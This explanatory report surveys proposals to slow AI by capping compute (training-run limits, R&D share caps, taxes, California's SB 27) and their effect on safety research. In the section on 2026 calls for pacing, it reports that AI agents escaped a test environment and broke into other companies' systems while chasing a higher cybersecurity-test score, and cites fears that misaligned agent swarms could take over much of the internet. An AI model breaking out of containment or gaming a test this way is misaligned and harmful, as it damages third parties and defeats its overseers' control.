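# Compute caps as a way to slow AI, and their effect on safety research

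## What compute is and why people propose to limit it

A compute cap is a binding limit on the computing power, or compute, that may be used to develop artificial intelligence. Proposals take three forms. A training-run cap bans anyone from training a model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. An R&D share cap limits the percentage of a company's compute that may go to improving its models. A chip-access limit restricts who may buy, make, rent or install AI chips, and how many. The United States already controls exports of advanced chips to China. The share cap is a newer idea, and *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill that would impose one from April 2027, along with a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next. Supporters of caps want to slow AI down, usually to give safety research time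 to catch up, though some of that research runs on the same chips.

### Operations, chips and chip-hours

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as multiplying two numbers, is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs.

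That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Large training runs use far more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that training Grok 4, released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That was the largest run Epoch AI had on record when it compiled the figure.

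To turn a count of operations into time and money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide it by what one chip gets through in an hour:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. One estimate assumes 15 to 35 percent utilisation for the main phase of training and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The Nvidia H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. It would take 47 days on 100,000 H100s.

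Companies use many kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI, now SpaceXAI. The estimates have wide error bars, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years. The 10^26 FLOP run above would have taken less than three days on all of OpenAI's chips combined, though OpenAI could not have joined them into one machine.

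### Where a developer's compute goes

Training is only one of the things these chips do. Running a trained model, whether to answer a question or to write a program, is inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a scheme by which companies would account for every chip-hour. With final training runs split off from other research, the main uses are these:

- Final training runs, which produce the models that a company releases.
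- Experiments and other exploration. Researchers try out ideas at small and medium scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that never leave the building.
- Inference for customers, through chat apps, coding tools and the interfaces on which other businesses build. One answer takes very little compute, but hundreds of millions of users can together consume more than the training did.
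- Inference inside the company. Coding agents, which are models that write and run programs on their own, help with the research, and models in training produce the practice attempts from which they then learn.
- Safety research, and the classifiers that scan customer traffic for misuse.

Some chips also stand idle, as spares or because a new rack has not yet started work.

Companies seldom publish how they divide their compute between R&D and inference. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025 and devoted a larger share to R&D in 2024. The run that produces the finished model takes a small part of R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they compared the estimated training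 compute of each company's released models with the spending it disclosed when it went public. The shares were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai.

Three companies are a small sample, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02. The shares also measure spending, and because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, exploration probably accounts for a somewhat smaller share of computing operations than of spending. Still, the three companies differ in size, country and business, and each spent most of its R&D money on something other than the models it released. A limit on the size of a single run would leave much of that spending unaffected.

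None of these estimates separates safety research from the rest. In a sample disclosure with made-up numbers, Dean and Larsen allocate 64 percent of a company's compute to capabilities R&D and 4 percent to all other R&D.

### Why limits fall on compute

A government could try to slow AI by restricting data, algorithms, talent or money, but most proposals focus on compute, partly because it strongly affects how well a model performs. Researchers have found patterns, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink smoothly as its training compute grows. Its capabilities also improve, though less predictably and with occasional jumps. Developers have therefore used more and more compute, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

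Compute is also easier to control than the other inputs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues name four properties that explain why. Large-scale AI development is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Compute is excludable because a seller or a government can withhold physical chips, whereas an algorithm can travel in a paper or in somebody's head. It is quantifiable because anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, the supply chain is complex but concentrated. A handful of companies dominate several steps, such as chip design and the manufacture of chipmaking machines, and at some steps a single company dominates.

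The sums involved make secrecy even harder. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Outsiders can also track the hardware. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped enough of them that quarter to equal 2 million H100s.

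Limiting compute has several weaknesses as a way to slow AI. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. A cap set at a fixed number of operations therefore allows more capable models each year. Some powerful specialised systems also need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Heim and colleagues favour using compute to govern AI, but warn that this can expose private data or give a great deal of power to whoever controls the chips. They would exempt small-scale computing entirely. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that the top labs together probably used less than half of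 all AI compute, so a rule that binds only those labs would leave out a large share.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of fast development but said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself so that society could prepare.

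A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The frontier means the most capable current models. The signers wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research itself, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the signers wanted the means to slow AI in case that ever became necessary. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI lab.

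In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also signed, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer, and that the OpenAI incident had shown him what a swarm of badly aligned agents would attempt. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. His plan starts with giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company. Companies in democracies would then adopt common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The last step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

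Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, which date back to 2023. The question then was "what would you do with the extra time", and models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting a model's aims and behaviour to match what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, the value of a slowdown depends mainly on how much safety research gets done during it.

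Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's account of the problem but objected to Anthropic's role in solving it. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each of Amodei's proposals suited the company. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because governments put them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who stay only as long as an AI company allows, and who may hope for a job there, reminded him more of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the fraudulent energy company Enron. His objection doesn't settle whether anyone should limit AI development, but it is a reason to doubt limits that the industry designs and polices by itself, and to prefer limits on quantities that an outsider can measure.

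Compute is the obvious candidate for a limit. Within days of the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out options for American regulation, several of which would dictate how companies divide their chips. It pointed out that a company barred from using compute to build better models has to use it for something else, and gave two main possibilities, serving more customers or doing more safety research.

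### Thresholds that trigger duties

Laws already use training compute to set reporting thresholds. Developers may exceed these thresholds, but they take on legal duties when they do. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents, and the largest of them must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it.

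Grok 4's training compute was about fifty times the European threshold and five times the Californian one. Both laws required xAI to file paperwork and take precautions for a model of that size, whereas a cap on training runs at either threshold would have made the model illegal.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They advise against letting compute alone decide what a developer must do about a model, because it is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for danger. That advice counts against a cap meant to pick out dangerous models, but it has less force against one meant to slow the whole field, which doesn't need to sort one model from another. However, the choice of number matters much more for a cap than for a reporting rule. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025)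 projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Under a reporting rule, that growth would mean more companies to supervise, while a ban at the same level would rule out nearly everything that leading developers planned to train.

### Capabilities research and safety research

Advocates of caps want to hold back capabilities research, the work that makes AI models more capable. It includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation of training data, and training itself. Safety research aims to make models controllable, understandable and well-behaved, with little effect on how capable they are. For example, looking for a faster way to train a model is capabilities research, while testing whether the finished model cheats when it detects no monitoring is safety research.

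Many projects advance both safety and capabilities, so any cap that treats the two differently needs a rule for mixed cases. Dean and Larsen would count a project as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, whatever its effect on safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way, and would rather misclassify some harmless work than miss disguised capabilities work. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want a narrower one, partly because companies could then use their remaining compute to improve safety.

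A compute cap meant to slow capabilities research could also slow safety research, depending on how much compute safety research needs. The AI Futures Project says some kinds need a lot, either for experiments done in advance or for closer monitoring of models while they run. A cap could deny this work the large models it studies, or make it share a shrinking supply of compute with everything else. It could also help safety research if chips that would have trained the next model went to safety researchers instead, and if those researchers had longer to use them.

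## Limits on the size of a training run

A training-run cap bans runs above a fixed number of operations, as a substitute for a limit on what models can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, would rather limit dangerous abilities directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody can find out what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. A developer can, however, estimate the size of a run before it starts.

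Proposed caps on the compute used in a training run differ by a factor of a thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil chose 10^24 FLOP for a draft treaty in 2023. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, chose 10^27 FLOP in the section *How to not build AGI* of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team also chose 10^24 FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft agreement for the United States and China.

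### From operations to chips and days

A simple formula gives the training compute of a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word), the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP.

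Suppose that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak. A thousand chips then deliver 4 × 10^17 per second and finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour the bill is about $1.4 million. The same thousand chips would need very different times for other runs:

| Training compute | Limit or model | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
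| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti–Wasil treaty: regulation begins | 42 minutes |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI agreement: approval and monitoring begin | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI agreement: limit on retraining a finished model | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in both the Miotti–Wasil treaty and the MIRI agreement | 29 days |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
| 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.7 years |
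| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Claude Opus 4 | 12 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 | 40 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's cap | 79 years |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, comes from Scher and colleagues. The others are estimates by Epoch AI, which labels the one for Claude Opus 4 speculative. All four models date from 2025. Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, but if the largest runs have kept growing since Grok 4 at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI found, the largest now uses several times 10^27 FLOP. In that case, Aguirre's cap, which was above every run when he proposed it, would already limit the largest runs.

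A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be far more restrictive. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times that amount, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025.

### The Miotti–Wasil treaty

Miotti and Wasil proposed a ban modelled on arms-control treaties. States would have prohibited both civilians and armed forces from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Because the ban covered possession, OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. For systems between the "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers would have had to show that they followed safety rules, such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits.

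States would review the upper threshold at least once a year to keep up with better methods. The text defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not restrict research into it. States would also negotiate to create an international agency to study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The draft gives other safety researchers no exemption. It is short and leaves many details undefined. For example, states must report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but no article gives a number of chips.

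### Aguirre's two limits

Aguirre proposes capping the total compute behind any model output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed of any AI system at 10^20 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. An ordinary cap on training runs would let a company run a legal model on as many chips as it could buy, which the speed cap would prevent.

Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sketch how the other measures might be introduced. The US government would first order companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The order would cover any company based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The government would press other countries to do the same, and could lift its own order if they refused. Within about a year, it would require developers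 to register large runs and chipmakers to add controls to their hardware. An international agency would come later, with power to lower the limits as algorithms improved or to raise them if developers could offer something close to proof of safety.

Aguirre calls compute a blunt tool and doesn't expect the caps to be enough on their own. He thinks a cap probably won't prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across a wide range of tasks and can act by itself, unless it is set quite low. He relies on the caps mainly to stop a runaway advance to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. For systems below the caps, he would use licences and strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm a system causes whether or not anyone can show negligence.

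### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward superintelligence until it can be made safe, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission would count as trying to build it. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under the council would run the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

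The agreement bans all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission. For a run between the two, the developer must:

- report the run in advance, with all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the operations;
- give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data;
- obtain written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the training site, either of whom may refuse;
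- use only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains;
- hand over copies of the model, during and after training, whenever the technical body requests them.

The technical body may pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The inspectors may not take away data or storage devices.

A separate rule would require owners to keep any chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast network connection or work together on a task, and a group with more total memory than 16 H100s also qualifies. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s,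 used efficiently and with low-precision arithmetic, would take a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore secretly pass the lower threshold much more easily than the upper one.

To stop better methods from eroding these limits, the agreement also restricts research. Article VIII covers four areas:

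- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to train across scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or to evade the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify each restricted topic as controlled, meaning that governments monitor the work, or prohibited. The ban on prohibited topics would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think these restrictions are necessary.

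### What the MIRI agreement allows safety researchers

The agreement contains no general exemption for safety research, but much of the field would stay legal because Article VIII covers only work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Researchers could keep running models of any size that existed before the agreement, to test them or study their inner workings. They could retrain those models with up to 10^23 FLOP, though any run above 10^22 would need approval. They could also train small models of their own freely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university lab owns, so many academic groups could keep their chips on the premises. A group with more chips would have to work in a monitored facility, perhaps by remote access.

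New training methods would face more obstacles. If a team invented a way to train models to be more honest and wanted to try it in a run of 10^23 FLOP, the technical body would first have to add the method to the whitelist, and both inspectors would have to approve the run. If the method also made models much more capable, or much cheaper to train, Article VIII could forbid the work at any scale.

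Researchers would depend on carve-outs for anything above the limits. The technical body may authorise them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. A carve-out can permit a supervised run of more than 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. But the technical body would not have to grant one, and either the United States or China could veto it. Without a carve-out, safety researchers could not train a new model on the scale of those leading companies already sell, let alone a stronger one.

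### Why the numbers differ

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a dangerous AI. Scaling laws don't settle the question, because prediction errors are hard to translate into practical abilities and the laws apply only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI concludes that the limit should err on the low side, well below today's frontier. It also allows for progress during the one to two years it expects before an agreement takes effect, citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. MIRI still calls its threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins.

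The gap between 10^24 and 10^27 therefore partly reflects a disagreement about purpose. Aguirre accepts further progress under regulation, up to a limit some way ahead, while MIRI thinks the danger may be too near to risk any further progress. A lower cap is harder to enforce because a violation takes fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable as the threshold falls. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s.

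### What counts toward the limit

A ban needs an exact count, and the choice of counting method can decide whether a run is legal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, an industry body's guidance for reporting rules, accepts two methods. A developer may use a formula based on the model's design, or multiply the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, the formula gives 10^24 FLOP. The chip method gives about 2.5 × 10^24, because it assumes the chips always run at peak speed. The difference hardly matters for a report, but a cap would need to specify one method.

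The rules for counting operations also need to address number format, because chips work faster when they use fewer binary digits (bits) per number. The Frontier Model Forum would count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues convert operations to a 16-bit standard, but use the plain total if that is higher, so nobody can shrink the count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Miotti and Wasil defined their unit as a 32-bit operation but gave no rules for converting other formats or for the harder cases below, which Aguirre and MIRI treat differently.

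**Fine-tuning an existing model.** Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model. Aguirre adds its compute to all the compute used to make the original, so a developer who fine-tuned Grok 4 would start at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same rule would outlaw fine-tuning almost every leading model. MIRI instead sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training after the main phase, which includes all further training of models that predate the agreement. This limit applies to each run, and the definitions leave unclear whether two successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on one model would count together. Inspectors could refuse the second run, since both exceed 10^22 FLOP.

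In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more compute than the updates that follow. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the final model, which includes the attempts. MIRI's definition of a training run explicitly covers reinforcement learning but doesn't separate the attempts from the updates. A developer could argue that only the updates count, so the agreement would need a further rule on whether the attempts count too.

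**Training on another model's output.** In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Keep the Future Human counts the compute used to train both. If the teacher were the size of Grok 4, a student trained with only 10^24 FLOP would have another 5 × 10^26 added to its total. This stops a developer from passing off a powerful model as one that took little compute, but the accounting could be very difficult, because the teacher may itself have learned from other models. Aguirre would trace the chain back until it reaches material that a human has significantly changed. MIRI's definitions count only the student's own run. MIRI relies instead on inspectors, who would see the training data of any run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse it.

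**Long inference.** Models often do better when they work on a problem for longer, and Aguirre's total includes the computation this takes. If training took 9 × 10^26 FLOP, any one output could use another 10^26, which would take 100,000 chips a month at the speed assumed above. An agent whose every step builds on the last would gradually reach the limit. MIRI sets no limit on inference, because it judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't clearly able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Scher and colleagues wrote that governments would have to control inference as well once models could automate much of AI research. A year later, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* thought their companies might be close to that point, so this part of MIRI's agreement already looks out of date.

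MIRI applies its limits to every model that a developer trains, released or not, and counts a large search over training settings as a training run. Aguirre leaves out trials that people have looked at and rejected, and the Frontier Model Forum also leaves out discarded branches. Excluding discarded runs makes sense for measuring one model's ability, since a discarded model contributes nothing directly to the one that survives, but it does little to limit research. Under Aguirre's cap, a company could train a hundred experimental models of 10^26 FLOP each, discard them all and keep what its researchers had learned, and none of those 10^28 operations would count toward the model it finally released.

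## Limits on the share of compute spent on improving models

Under an R&D share cap of 15 percent, a company with a million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 of them to improve its models, whether on one large run or ten thousand small ones. The other 850,000 would have to serve customers, do other permitted work or stand idle. Discarded experiments would count toward the cap, unlike under Aguirre's proposal.

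The case for limiting R&D compute is that a cap on training runs would leave most of it alone. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs take only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that most algorithmic progress (improvements in method that let the same compute produce a more capable model) comes from the other nine-tenths, which makes a limit on R&D compute the closest thing to a brake on AI progress. Calero concedes that a training-run cap would also slow some research on methods, because certain discoveries only work at scale. No amount of experimenting with models the size of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 would have produced today's step-by-step reasoning.

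### Two designs from the AI Futures Project

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed capping the share indirectly by setting minimums for other uses of compute. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, which would leave no more than 5 percent for capabilities research. The company could keep earning money from its existing models while developing new ones much more slowly.

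Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, so that auditors don't have to decide which projects are really about safety. A company that slipped capabilities research into the 25 percent would pay for all of it and share the benefits with every competitor. The AI Futures Project still expects this work to produce some capabilities progress, so it models the safety share as equivalent to another 5 percent of compute for capabilities research, for a total of 10 percent.

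Companies could use the compute reserved for customers to produce training data. An outside firm could generate data with a company's model, grade it and send it back, or the company could train on the logs of its customers' conversations. The proposal would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Raising the minimum share of compute for customers to 100 percent would amount to a pause on new models, which the AI Futures Project suggests as a stopgap. Even then, companies could stockpile training data before the rule began, and their engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

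In November, Dean and Larsen put forward a simpler version for the same group. It caps capabilities research alone, at 15 percent in their main estimate, and lets each company divide the rest as it likes. Their illustration of the change uses a slightly looser setting of 20 percent and an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
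| Classifiers that scan for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen address the customer loophole by counting the compute used to answer customers toward the capabilities total if the company trains on those answers. For the imaginary company, this raises the starting figure from 64 to 66 percent.

In the illustration, other R&D nearly triples, but the cap doesn't guarantee that. A company could give all of the freed compute to paying customers and leave its safety researchers with no more than they had before. The November version also requires someone to classify every job as capabilities or other work, which the August version was meant to avoid. Companies would log their workloads, and outside auditors would check the resulting reports.

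The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in any rule of this kind, because the same percentage applies to every leading company and a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. A system in which assessors judge how risky each company is would be easier to abuse. The project's main complaint about a constant percentage is that most of the extra time comes too early. It would rather slow progress later, when models are more dangerous and more useful to safety researchers. A waiting period is better at that. For example, if companies had to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it for research, the rule would slow progress very little while models contributed little to research, and a great deal once they did most of it.

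### Calero's cap, tax and backstop

Calero would cap the total compute that each company uses for R&D in a year, regardless of what share of the company's compute that is. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax on R&D compute above a certain amount, set to spare small developers, and the rate would rise as a company approached the cap. A separate cap on individual training runs would serve as a backstop.

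The argument for using both a cap and a tax comes from the economics of pollution. A cap suits harm that arrives suddenly once a threshold is crossed, as a loss of control over AI might, while a tax suits harm that grows steadily, such as disruption that society needs time to adapt to. With a cap, the government knows how much compute companies will use but not what the limit will cost them, while with a tax it knows the cost but not how much compute they will use. A tax also lets the most valuable research go ahead while pricing out the rest.

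Under a tax, companies gradually use more R&D compute, because improving methods make them willing to pay more for it. Calero counts this partly as a benefit because it reduces the overhang, the unused potential in better chips and methods that builds up under a limit and can cause a fast jump when the limit ends. The drawback is that the tax becomes less effective at slowing AI over time.

The training-run cap prevents a company from putting a whole year's R&D allowance into a single run. If final runs normally use a tenth of R&D compute, such a run could be ten times the usual size. A run cap also takes effect sooner than a limit on R&D, because reducing experiments slows the development of new methods only after some delay. A company trying to cheat would also find it harder to disguise a giant training run as serving customers than to disguise thousands of small experiments.

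This scheme reserves no compute for safety research. Calero would raise a company's R&D cap if the company submitted a convincing safety case, a structured argument that it could manage the risks of faster progress. Safety work would then help the company get more compute for its other R&D. Until the safety case was approved, safety researchers would have to compete with capabilities researchers for the capped compute.

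Some uses of compute are hard to classify, such as generating artificial data or running models for the finance department. Calero would count any compute that a company controls, including paid access to other companies' models, if the output helps its R&D. A company might also evade a cap by splitting itself into several legal entities, so the rule would have to count related entities as one. Even a well-enforced cap would leave companies free to learn from published research and from each other. It would also restrict only the leaders and let others catch up, which makes some risks worse. Calero suggests no figures for the cap or the tax, and isn't sure that a slowdown will ever be desirable.

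### A fixed share of a growing stock

A share cap allows more compute every time the company installs more chips, whereas Calero's cap stays the same until a regulator changes it.

Suppose a company has one million H100-equivalents and uses 64 percent of them for capabilities R&D, as in Dean and Larsen's example. A 15 percent cap takes effect, and the company's total compute triples every year, which is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. After *t* years the cap allows 0.15 × 3^*t* million H100-equivalents for R&D. That equals the old level of 0.64 million when

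*t* = ln(0.64 ÷ 0.15) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.3 years.

| Time since the cap began | Total compute | R&D compute with the cap | R&D compute without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 640,000 |
| 1 year | 3,000,000 | 450,000 | 1,920,000 |
| 1.3 years | 4,270,000 | 640,000 | 2,730,000 |
| 2 years | 9,000,000 | 1,350,000 | 5,760,000 |

After about 16 months, the company's researchers have as much compute as they had before the cap, but without the cap they would have more than four times as much. On these assumptions, R&D compute stays about 16 months behind where it would have been, but it still triples every year. To hold it at 150,000 H100-equivalents, a regulator would have to cut the share to 5 percent after one year and to 1.7 percent after two.

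How long R&D compute takes to return to its old level depends on how fast a company's total compute grows and what share went to R&D before the limit. At the pace of OpenAI's recent growth, about seventeenfold in two years, R&D compute would recover in about a year. If total compute only doubled each year, recovery would take a little over two years. A company that had used half its compute for R&D, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, would recover in 13 months if its total tripled yearly.

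A share cap could affect how fast companies buy chips. Under a 15 percent cap, a company that wants one more chip for R&D has to install nearly seven. That is expensive unless the company can sell what the other chips produce, but the cap encourages it to serve customers. Calero points out that revenue, investment and R&D reinforce one another, so the extra sales could help pay for faster growth. The cap could also slow purchases, since Calero expects a restriction lasting several years to reduce demand for compute as models improve more slowly.

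### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a bill that would put an R&D share cap into California law. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists it as a proposal that the legislature has not yet considered. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Lifland and colleagues, who have analysed its provisions, support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it.

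The cap would apply to "very large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past twelve months, counting compute and staff pay. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

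Each of these developers could use no more than a given percentage of its compute for frontier AI R&D, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves this percentage, its most important term, blank. A 50 percent cap would have little effect on a company that already uses half its compute for R&D, while a 5 percent cap would cut that company's R&D compute by 90 percent.

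The bill pairs the cap with a waiting period, whose length it also leaves blank. The period starts when a developer last changes the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, offer it to customers and run it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier R&D, or use its output to make material improvements to how the developer designs or trains frontier models. Customers could therefore use a new model months before the company's own capabilities researchers can. Lifland and colleagues like the combination because the cap slows a company immediately, while the waiting period matters most once AI does most of the research.

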